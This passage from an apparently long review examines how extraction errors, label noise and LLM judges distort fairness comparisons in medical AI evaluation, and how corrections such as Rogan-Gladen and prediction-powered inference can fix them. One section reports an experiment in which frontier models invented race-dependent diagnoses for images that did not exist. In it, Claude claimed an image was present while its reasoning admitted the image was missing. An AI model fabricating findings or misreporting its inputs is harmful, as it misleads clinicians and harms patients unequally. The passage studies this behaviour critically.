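The same rates would make about 91% of all "No Finding" labels correct, far more than the 64.1% that the radiologist accepted. The radiologist may have used a stricter definition of normal. A report that mentions only a calcified aorta, which is common in old age, contains nothing on the labeller's list of diseases, but a radiologist might well consider it abnormal. A stricter definition would also produce worse results for older patients. Alternatively, the Boston test may have contained more obvious abnormalities than usual.

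The lack of a significant difference by sex or ethnicity is only partly reassuring. With about 600 reports for each sex and 400 for each ethnic category, the check could easily have missed a difference of five points between the sexes or seven between two ethnic categories. The "other" category also combines all patients who were neither White nor Black, including Asian and Hispanic patients.

The study covers only one label out of 14, so it can't show whether the labeller misses more pneumonias in one group. Its sample included only reports that the labeller had called normal, so the results can't be used to calculate the labeller's sensitivity or specificity for any group. All the text came from radiologists rather than models.

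Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid report labels by comparing a classifier's predictions with hospital records, assuming that patients with normal X-rays are less likely to die in hospital and tend to go home sooner. The predictions were about equally well calibrated for every group when measured against the "No Finding" labels. But the records showed that patients of "other" ethnicity died more often and stayed longer than White or Black patients with the same predicted chance of a normal X-ray. The labels may therefore have hidden a real difference, although people also die or stay in hospital for reasons unrelated to their lungs.

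### Are some patients really underdiagnosed?

The best-known claims about unequal performance in this field concern underdiagnosis, in which a model labels a sick patient as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large collections of chest X-rays in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. On MIMIC-CXR, one of the three collections, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

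Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated the labels by patient group, and they warn that the automatic labeller could be a large source of bias. Two of them, Zhang and Ghassemi, co-authored the radiologist's check published the following year.

That check covered the wrong labels for this purpose. The underdiagnosis rate includes only X-rays labelled as diseased, but the radiologist read only reports labelled as normal. The relevant mistake is a normal report labelled as diseased, because the patient then counts as underdiagnosed when a model correctly calls the X-ray normal.

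If the labeller mistook normal reports for disease at the same rate in every group, groups with more healthy patients would still have a larger share of false disease labels. The labeller failed to recognise 4 of the 30 normal reports in the Boston test. If it failed at that rate at every age, about a quarter of the disease labels for patients aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR would belong to normal reports, compared with about 4% for patients over 80. A perfect model would then appear to underdiagnose about a quarter of the younger patients labelled as having disease. The same calculation gives 11% for Black patients and 7% for White patients.

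These percentages come from only four reports, far too few to be reliable, but their direction matches the published gaps. Women, younger patients and Black patients all have more "No Finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR and higher measured underdiagnosis.

The third collection in the study, from the US National Institutes of Health, used a different labeller and showed a different pattern, with the highest rates for men and patients over 80. This comparison can't isolate the labeller's effect, because the collection also has a different list of diseases and comes from a research hospital that selects its patients. The estimate for patients over 80 is based on only 37 X-rays.

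A model's decision threshold is another possible explanation. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in each of two hospitals. AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any of them. But when every group had the same threshold, false positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

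If the labels were randomly wrong much more often for one racial group, that group's AUC should usually be lower. It wasn't, so large racial differences in random label error seem unlikely in these two hospitals. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues count an unmentioned finding as absent, so if radiologists left more minor findings out of one group's reports, a model that correctly detected those findings would be scored as having more false alarms for that group.

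Expert labels provide stronger evidence that some of the gaps are real. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, tested CheXzero, a vision-language model that returns a score for each disease instead of prose. On 666 CheXpert X-rays labelled by radiologists, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rates differed more between patient groups than those of three other radiologists. This comparison used neither a parser nor a report labeller, so extraction error can't explain the result. The paper reports some p-values below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which are not credible for 666 X-rays and probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples as separate data.

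On a Spanish collection that physicians labelled by hand, 45 of 48 findings had a gap of more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of these gaps must be based on very few patients, since one is 100 points. Yang, Liu and colleagues also report that underdiagnosis on MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The MIMIC-CXR labels came from text mining, so that figure has the same problem as the earlier study.

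The choice of reference can affect whether a test finds differences between patient groups. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) had a model outline vertebrae and discs on MRI scans of the neck, then scored its outlines both against experts' outlines and against those of a second model trained on some of the same data. Of 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age, none was significant against the experts' outlines, while 11 were significant against the second model's, all of them for age.

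The gap between age groups was smaller in the second comparison, 0.6 points instead of 2.7, but it became statistically significant because the two models agreed so closely that there was very little random variation. The same could happen with text if a labeller scores reports against labels from a closely related labeller, as in the CT evaluation described earlier.

### Generated reports: better for whom?

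Comparisons of model-written reports depend even more on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues used word overlap (ROUGE) and a score based on CheXpert labels to evaluate reports generated from MIMIC-CXR X-rays and summaries of radiologists' findings. The texts scored higher for younger and Black patients on ROUGE, but mostly higher for older and White patients on the label-based score. Texts about women scored higher than texts about men on both.

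ROUGE and the label-based scores disagree on the same texts, so at least one of them reflects something other than overall quality. ROUGE scores tended to be lower when the reference report was longer (a correlation of −0.21), and label-based scores tended to be higher when the patient had more positive findings (0.26). A group with sicker patients and longer reports would therefore tend to score worse on ROUGE and better on the labels, whatever the model did. Chen and colleagues interpret the disagreement as different metrics revealing different biases in the model. It could equally come from the metrics, and only human readers scoring a sample from each group could determine which explanation is right.

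An earlier result for Asian patients is similarly ambiguous. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) gives an average ROUGE-L of 24.6% for reports generated with the RAD-DINO image encoder, but 16.6% for Asian patients, the lowest-scoring group. Two other encoders showed almost the same drop, so a weakness in one encoder can't explain it. The cause could be a difference in how radiologists worded those patients' reports, something about the images, or the language model that all three systems shared.

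Some studies find no significant gap between groups. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compares RadCliQ scores, a composite of several report metrics, by sex, age and race, and interprets the lack of significant differences as evidence of equitable performance. But the scores for White and non-White women were 1.13 and 0.92, the largest gap in the comparison, and the test was apparently too imprecise to determine whether a gap of that size was real. As with the radiologist's check, finding no significant difference does not show that performance is equal.

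A language model may also have processed the reference reports. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compares groups using Spanish reports that ChatGPT translated into English before another model extracted the findings. Each step could lose more information from a long, complicated report than from a short one, which would again affect older patients most.

### When the prose and the form disagree

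A more basic problem is that extractors can disagree about whether a model has answered or abstained. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a "skin mole". Vohra told the models that an image was attached, but there wasn't one. The only information about the patient was a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", which varied by age, sex and race and was left out in one version. Vohra made 100 requests for each combination, or 11,700 in total.

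The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. The correct response was to leave the diagnosis empty. Claude always did so for the mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, Claude named a disease in 94 of 100 responses, almost always melanoma. The table shows what it wrote in the other fields.

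| Claude's reasoning | Diagnosis given | Diagnosis left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the image is missing | 62 | 6 |
| Does not acknowledge it | 32 | 0 |

For Claude's 100 responses about the white man, an extractor that reads the diagnosis field would record 6 abstentions, while one that reads the prose would record 68. Claude never named a disease when the same request described a 65-year-old Black man, so the difference between the two descriptions would be 94 percentage points by the diagnosis field but only about 32 by the prose. A third field, for whether an image was present, doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because Claude reported an image in all 100 responses about the white man.

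In this case the form is the better guide to what would happen in a hospital, because software would probably read the diagnosis field and ignore the reasoning. The prose is a better record of what the model had noticed. An evaluation that used only one of them would miss the contradiction. (The count of 62 also depends on extraction, since a language-model judge decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the missing image.)

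The other models behaved differently. Gemini nearly always abstained. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every description, at rates that depended on race. For chest X-rays, the rate was 64% for Black patients, 55% for white patients and 34% for patients described as "brown". For a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 responses, and none of those 77 acknowledged that the image was missing.

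Small changes in wording could remove the effect. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" for the 65-year-old white man, Claude went from answering melanoma 94% of the time to abstaining every time. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's answers in the case tested. A group difference measured with a single prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves with another.

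The invented diagnoses also followed real patterns of disease. Melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, and Vohra points out that the experiment can't distinguish a reasonable use of prevalence from a bias learned in training. Prevalence might explain which disease a model names, though it can't justify diagnosing an image that doesn't exist. The set-up was also artificial, since the models were falsely told that an image was attached and had to complete a form. The experiment shows that the choice of field can greatly change a measured group difference, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the image is present.

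Abstention depends on the prompt in medical models as well. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model abstained in 12% of cases when asked directly, and in 72% when it had to describe the image first. Before comparing abstention between patient groups, evaluators would need to know whether the groups rank in the same order under both prompts.

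### Skin tone and language

Dermatology would be a good place to look for unequal extraction error, because several benchmarks record skin type. *Skin-R1* (2025), which also tests fairness across skin tones, reports that the share of answers with an extractable diagnosis ranged from 57.12% to 100% across twelve models. It gives only one rate per model, so readers can't tell whether the missing diagnoses were spread evenly across skin tones. If the 57% model gave fewer extractable answers for dark skin, its fairness results would partly reflect failed extraction.

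*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) comes closer to the right design. Five dermatologists rated a model's reasoning on 1,000 cases, balanced across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which range from very light to very dark. The evaluation also used automated scores. Comparing automated scores with dermatologists' ratings of the same cases, separately for each skin type, would show whether the automated scores are less accurate for some patients.

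Language is in effect also a patient characteristic, since patients in Poland mostly have Polish records. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts assessed answers to open exam questions, and their agreement with a language-model judge had a kappa of 0.649. This is about as high as the agreement between German physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues, so it doesn't suggest that the judge performed poorly in Polish. But the tasks differ, and only a test of the same questions in several languages could show whether a judge is equally reliable in each.

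Such tests are uncommon. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 language-technology papers that mention language-model judges, of which 33 focus on multilingual settings or languages with little training data. It describes inconsistent results and too much trust in the judges. In software engineering, *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that most judges rarely failed to give a usable verdict, but some combinations of judge, language and prompt often produced unparseable or empty ones. A medical evaluation that dropped those cases would exclude more patients in some languages than in others.

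Studies of LLM judges in healthcare more broadly have rarely tested for bias between patient groups. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies, of which only one tested for demographic bias and 36 tested for no bias of any kind.

High overall agreement with experts doesn't show that errors fall equally on patient groups. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) report that, across the whole sample, automatic labels for X-ray reports agreed with each of two radiologists at a kappa of at least 0.910, nearly as high as the 0.952 between the radiologists. But if a group makes up 5% of a sample, its labels could be only 70% accurate while the overall accuracy was still 95%.

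## How far can extraction errors move a result, and can they be corrected?

If evaluators know how often an extractor errs, they can calculate how far it distorts an accuracy score and work back to the true accuracy. But they can only learn the error rates by having people read a sample of the answers. If that sample is too small or unrepresentative, the correction can move the result further from the truth.

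### The score equation

Let $t$ be a model's true accuracy, as a competent human reader would judge it. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the extractor's sensitivity and specificity, in this case the shares of correct and wrong answers that it marks as such. The observed score $p$ then has two parts, the correct answers that the extractor accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

$$p = q_1 t + (1 - q_0)(1 - t)$$

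Subtracting the true accuracy gives the extractor's net error:

$$b = p - t = (1 - q_0)(1 - t) - (1 - q_1)\,t$$

Only wrong answers can produce false acceptances, and only correct answers can produce false rejections. The score is therefore too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy is

$$t^* = \frac{1 - q_0}{(1 - q_0) + (1 - q_1)}$$

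*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language-model judge that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which puts the crossover at 75%. The score equation gives 54% for a model with a true accuracy of 40% and 84% for one with a true accuracy of 90%. The 50-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to 30 points in the scores, even though the judge has the same error rates for both models.

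In general, if the extractor's error rates are the same for two models, the observed difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, known as Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect extractor, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and 0.6 for the judge above.

On very hard tests, most of a model's score could come from wrong answers that the judge accepted. On the rare skin disease test, the weakest of the five models listed earlier had a judged accuracy of 4.3%. A judge that accepts one in 20 wrong answers would give a score of 5% to a model that never made a correct diagnosis.

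### Solving for the true accuracy

Rearranging the score equation gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Here, a correct answer takes the place of the disease, and the extractor takes the place of the test.

The correction works well for a single score when the error rates are well measured, but comparisons are harder. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of two equally large groups of patients, and the extractor's specificity is 90% for both. Its sensitivity is 95% for group A but only 85% for group B, perhaps because the answers about group B contain more hedging.

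| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 points |
| Observed score | 69.5% | 62.5% | 7 points |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity of 90% | 74.4% | 65.6% | 8.75 points |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 points |

The extractor's errors alone create a 7-point gap between the groups, and correcting both groups with the same error rates widens it. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both scores and then divides both by $J$, which is 0.8 here, so the gap becomes 7 / 0.8 = 8.75 points. Because $J$ is less than 1 for any imperfect extractor, a shared correction always enlarges the gap. This is appropriate if the extractor errs equally often in both groups, since equal errors shrink real gaps, but not if the extractor caused the gap.

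The same thing can happen when evaluators compare models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two general-purpose models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's scores as judge made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Applying a shared correction to both models widened this apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval that entirely favored Qwen.

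The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Dividing the raw gap by Qwen's $J$ gives almost exactly the 33 points. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model's answers removed the false conclusion, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

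### When does a scoring error become a false difference?

A comparison is wrong by the difference between the two net errors:

$$(p_A - p_B) - (t_A - t_B) = b_A - b_B$$

In the two-group example, $b_A$ is −0.5 points and $b_B$ is −7.5 points, which gives the false gap of 7 points. A comparison is therefore reliable only if the two net errors are equal. Even equal sensitivity and specificity don't guarantee this, because $b$ also depends on the true accuracy.

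*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tests the identity on non-medical data. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received one of several follow-up messages, such as a neutral request to reconsider or a statement of confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, using text rules and, for ambiguous cases, a language-model judge.

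The scorer had an overall F1 of 91.6% on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across messages. With only 48 responses per message, this variation could be due to chance.

The more convincing test used 300 model-question pairs. For each pair, another language model relabelled the responses to several messages. According to the automatic scorer, the statement of confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with the neutral message. With the new labels, the increase was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the automatic scorer had overstated it by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, although one shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points.

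All the reference labels in this study came from language models, so the 2.3 points may also be wrong. A second model, from a different developer, gave the same figure, but changing seven of the 600 labels would have reduced that figure to zero. The study is good evidence that a scorer with a high F1 can seriously distort a comparison, but weaker evidence about which result is right.

A medical evaluation could use the same design to compare two models, with physicians reading both models' answers to the same cases. This removes the variation between cases from the comparison. Patient groups can't be compared this way because each patient belongs to only one group.

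### Errors in the reference labels

So far we have assumed that the reference labels are correct and that errors arise only when the extractor misreads the model's output. Automatic reference labels add a second source of error, and its effect depends heavily on how common the finding is.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated how results change when a language model makes errors extracting labels from radiology reports. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 cases, with the disease present in 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% of them. They separately varied the labeller's sensitivity, its specificity and the accuracy of the diagnostic model under evaluation, each from 90% to 100%.

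The clearest results are for a perfect diagnostic model. At a prevalence of 10%, there are 1,000 patients with the disease and 9,000 without it. A labeller with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity adds 900 false positives. The model correctly calls those 900 patients healthy, but the evaluation counts them as missed cases, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or 53%. With a labeller specificity of 95%, it would be 69%. (The paper's abstract attaches the 53% to a specificity of 95%, but its results section and the arithmetic both give 90%.)

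Measured specificity stayed above 98% in the same setting. At a prevalence of 90%, the pattern reversed, and a labeller that missed 10% of cases reduced the perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%. False positive labels are therefore the main concern for rare findings. At a prevalence of 10%, raising the labeller's specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty in measured sensitivity by up to 24 points, while the same improvement in the labeller's sensitivity reduced it by up to 6 points.

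A perfect model's measured sensitivity equals the labeller's positive predictive value. In the pneumothorax calculation described earlier, that value was 80% for White patients and 64% for Black patients, so a perfect model would appear 16 percentage points less sensitive for Black patients.

### When the same mistake happens twice

The simulated errors above were independent, so the labeller and the diagnostic model made the same mistakes only by chance. Independent errors usually make a good model look worse than it is, but shared errors can make it look better.

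Suppose an evaluation labels fluid on the left and right of the chest separately, and uses the same labeller on the radiologist's report and the model's. The labeller doesn't count "blunting of the costophrenic angle" as a sign of fluid. If the radiologist describes blunting on the left and the model describes it on the right, the labeller finds no fluid in either report, and the evaluation scores the model's wrong answer as full agreement.

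Chavoshi and colleagues calculated the best and worst scores that label errors could produce, depending on how much the errors overlap, though they didn't study a shared labeller. The table applies their formulas to a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a labeller with 90% for both, and a prevalence of 30%.

| Mistakes of the model and the labeller | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
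|---|---|---|
| Coincide as often as possible | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Are independent | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| Coincide as rarely as possible | 61.8% | 74.2% |

(The paper's own illustration of this case prints 81.6% and 95.2% for the first row, which don't follow from its formula.)

The same labels could overstate this model's sensitivity by about 11 points or understate it by about 18. The first row is an extreme case, but a model trained on a labeller's output could approach it by learning to reproduce the labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity and specificity alone can't show which row applies. To find out, people have to read the model's text and the radiologist's report for the same cases, without using the labeller's output for either.

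### Answers that drop out

Leaving out unparsed outputs causes a different problem, because the remaining cases are no longer a fair sample. The best demonstration again comes from outside medicine. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) used language models and older programs to infer the race of about 18,000 North Carolina voters from their names, and compared the results with the voters' own reports.

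Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters. It was right for 89.3% of those it labelled, or 45.1% of all voters. An older program, pyethnicity, labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. On the voters Haiku had labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, so Haiku's apparent advantage came entirely from skipping difficult names.

The missing labels also distorted the estimated age gap between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, partly because Haiku disproportionately failed to label older Black voters. Filling the blanks with another program's labels removed the error caused by missing labels, but not the error caused by wrong ones.

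A confusion matrix, the table of extracted labels against true ones, can't correct for selection bias if it omits the outputs from which no label was extracted. Suppose a medical model is right for 70% of patients in each of two groups, and every label the parser extracts is correct. The parser extracts a label from 95% of the correct answers in both groups. It does the same for 95% of the wrong answers in group A but only 60% in group B, where wrong answers tend to be long and run into the length limit. With unparsed outputs excluded, accuracy is 70.0% for group A and 78.7% for group B. The parser's sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers are both 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen correction leaves both accuracy figures unchanged.

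The remedy is to keep every case and treat "unparsed" as "not marked correct", which gives a raw score of 66.5% in both groups. If the human readers also check unparsed outputs, they will find that the parser's true sensitivity is 95%, and correcting for this recovers 70%. They then count an answer the parser missed as an extraction error, and a real refusal as a case without a correct diagnosis.

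### Two ways to use a checked sample

Correction in practice starts with a sample of answers that people have read. Suppose physicians check 200 randomly chosen answers from each group in the two-group example, and the results happen to match the true rates exactly:

| Physicians' verdict | Extractor's verdict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 133 | 119 |
| Correct | Wrong | 7 | 21 |
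| Wrong | Correct | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 54 | 54 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the sensitivity (119 / 140 for group B) and specificity (54 / 60) from these counts to adjust the scores on the full test.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same counts more directly. In group B, the physicians marked 140 answers correct and the extractor marked 125, so the extractor's score was 7.5 points too low. Adding this to the full-test score of 62.5% gives 70%. For group A the adjustment is half a point, which also gives 70%. As a formula, with $m$ checked answers, extractor verdicts $\hat{Y}_j$ and physician verdicts $Y_j$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the estimate is

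$$\hat{t} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the extractor's labels get. If those labels are nearly uninformative, their weight falls towards zero and the result depends almost entirely on the physicians' labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such protection, because in that case it divides by a $J$ close to zero.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen. When each verdict is either correct or incorrect, PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

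### How many answers do people need to check?

Any corrected score is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates. With $n$ test answers, $m_1$ checked answers that are truly correct and $m_0$ that are truly wrong, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{t}) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1 + q_0 - 1)^2}$$

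The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. Lee and colleagues also add an imaginary success and failure to each checked group, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. The first term shrinks as the test grows, and an automatic extractor makes a larger test easy to run. The other two shrink only when people check more answers. Because the formula divides by $J^2$, halving $J$ quadruples the variance even if nothing else changes, so poor extractors produce wider intervals.

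In their simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 checked ones, this interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw score hardly ever did.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 checked answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That number is optimistic for most purposes because the example has a raw score of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which makes the corrected accuracy zero. Accuracy can't be negative, so most of the lower half of the interval is cut off. With the same judge and a raw score of 70%, the formula requires about 540 checked answers.

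Measuring a gap between two groups requires more, because both scores are uncertain. The table applies formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen, Lu and colleagues to the two-group example, assuming random samples and an unlimited number of automatically scored answers.

| Method | Uncertainty in the gap, 40 checked per group | 200 checked per group | Checked per group for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
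| Physicians' labels alone | ±20 points | ±9.0 points | about 650 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | ±17 points | ±7.5 points | about 450 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±14 points | ±6.1 points | about 300 |
| PPI++ | ±13 points | ±5.6 points | about 250 |

With 200 checked answers per group, the Rogan-Gladen interval still includes a real gap of 7 points. Most of the physician checks described earlier covered 50 to 200 answers in total, far too few to correct a comparison between patient groups.

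The same limit applied to Crayton. With 48 checked responses for each message, a separate correction changed one difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7. Relabelling the 300 matched pairs directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

Automatic scoring doesn't always add precision to the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was no more precise for any of the seven than an average of the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, even at a true accuracy of 50%, where its advantage is greatest. A team with 500 physician labels and a mediocre extractor may therefore get a more precise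 estimate from the labels alone.

### When the checked sample differs from the test

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction to the more precise prediction-powered inference because they expect evaluators to reuse old checked samples. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the extractor's average error is the same in the checked sample and in the test. That error depends on the share of answers that are correct, so it changes whenever the accuracy changes.

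Suppose evaluators correct group B's score with answers from an easier test, on which the model was right 90% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the extractor's score is 12.5 points too low on the easier test, compared with 7.5 points for group B. Prediction-powered inference would then give 75% for group B instead of 70%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 70%, because it uses sensitivity and specificity separately.

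This advantage lasts only while those rates stay the same, and they may change if the new answers are longer or include more near misses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length or style could affect the judge, and suggest estimating separate rates, for example for short and long responses.

Fiedler's results are also evidence against reusing error rates from another model. On mathematics questions, the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between Gemma and Qwen, and the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Yet correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model gave a difference of 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference. On biology questions, the shared correction got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead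 at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

The safest correction is to label a fresh random sample from the test itself, for each model and each group, and then apply prediction-powered inference. Reusing old error rates saves money but needs evidence that they still apply.

A sample chosen to include many hard answers creates a similar problem. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 91.6% on the balanced sample but 66.9% on such a sample of 550 answers. Weighting the answers can correct for this. If physicians read half of the near misses and 2% of the other answers, each near miss they read should count as 2 answers and each of the others as 50. Evaluators can calculate these weights only if they recorded how they chose the sample.

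### Small groups

Every method has the most trouble with small groups. Suppose physicians check 40 answers from group A, of which 28 are correct. If the extractor's true sensitivity is 95%, there is a 24% chance that it makes no mistakes on those 28. The evaluators would then estimate its sensitivity as 100% and conclude that there was nothing to correct. Using the rates measured in a larger group avoids this noise but brings back the false gap from the two-group example.

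When labels have more than two values, the same sample provides even fewer items for estimating each error rate. The correction still works in principle, using a full table of error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity, but a labeller that returns "present", "absent" or "uncertain" has six error rates to estimate for each finding and each group. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with six categories and 200 checked items, the correction reduced most of the errors, but for one category with a true count of 300, the corrected count was 280, hardly closer than the raw count of 322.

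Other information about the patients can help to some extent. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe a method for comparing a model's performance between groups when only a few cases have expert labels. It has three steps:

1. Within each group, use the labelled cases to learn how the true diagnosis relates to the model's prediction and to other recorded facts, such as age.
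2. Estimate the probability of the diagnosis for every unlabelled case in the group.
3. Calculate the group's sensitivity or false positive rate from these probabilities, then compare the groups.

Gao and Gronsbell used this method to check whether a chest X-ray classifier detected enlarged hearts equally well in women and men. They had 500 X-rays with radiologists' labels and 64,740 without. Compared with using the 500 alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated difference in sensitivity by 61% and that of the estimated difference in false positive rates by 56%. An audit using only labelled X-rays would have needed about 1,280 to estimate the difference in sensitivity as precisely. The results suggested that sensitivity might differ between the sexes.

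The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, either overall or within each group. It is also less reliable in very small groups. In a simulation with 100 labelled cases, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, although the alternatives did no better.

An older method that assumes a fixed relationship between the model's score and the diagnosis did much worse when that assumption was false. Its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 70% of the time with 400 labelled cases, but less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true difference.

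The classifier in the X-ray audit returned a number, so there was no text to misread. If evaluators used the same method on a VLM's reports, the extracted diagnosis would replace that number, and the audit would measure the model and the extractor together. To separate their errors, people would also have to read a sample of the reports from each group.

Another approach is to improve the verdicts before calculating any score. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) recalibrates a judge's confidence for many groups of answers at once, but this also needs human labels that cover each group.

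### What should an evaluation report?

A single figure for agreement with physicians is not enough to redo any of these corrections. Fiedler and Crayton both propose reporting checklists, and for a medical evaluation the essential items are these:

- For every model and patient group, the number of test answers that the extractor marked correct, marked wrong and could not parse, with refusals counted separately.
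- For the same models and groups, the four counts in the checked-sample table above, with a further row for unparsed outputs. These give the sensitivity, the specificity and $J$, and readers can calculate confidence intervals from them.
- How the evaluators chose the checked answers, including the probability of selection if they favoured hard cases or small groups.
- Who read the answers, what they could see, which rules they followed for hedged or partly correct diagnoses, and how often they disagreed. Every correction treats these readers as the truth.
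- The exact rules, prompt and version of the extractor, and whether the same tool also produced the reference labels. If it did, readers also need results for a sample in which people labelled both texts.
- The raw and corrected results, the correction method, and a confidence interval for each difference as well as for each score. The interval should include the uncertainty from the checked sample.

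An evaluation of findings should also report the counts separately for each finding, because prevalence has a large effect on sensitivity and specificity. Publishing the answers and both sets of verdicts for each case would be better still, since readers could match cases between models or try a different rule for uncertain diagnoses.

If $J$ is low or differs clearly between the groups, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. An evaluation with 40 checked answers per group could still report its raw gap of 7 points, but it would have to add that extraction errors alone might explain the whole gap.
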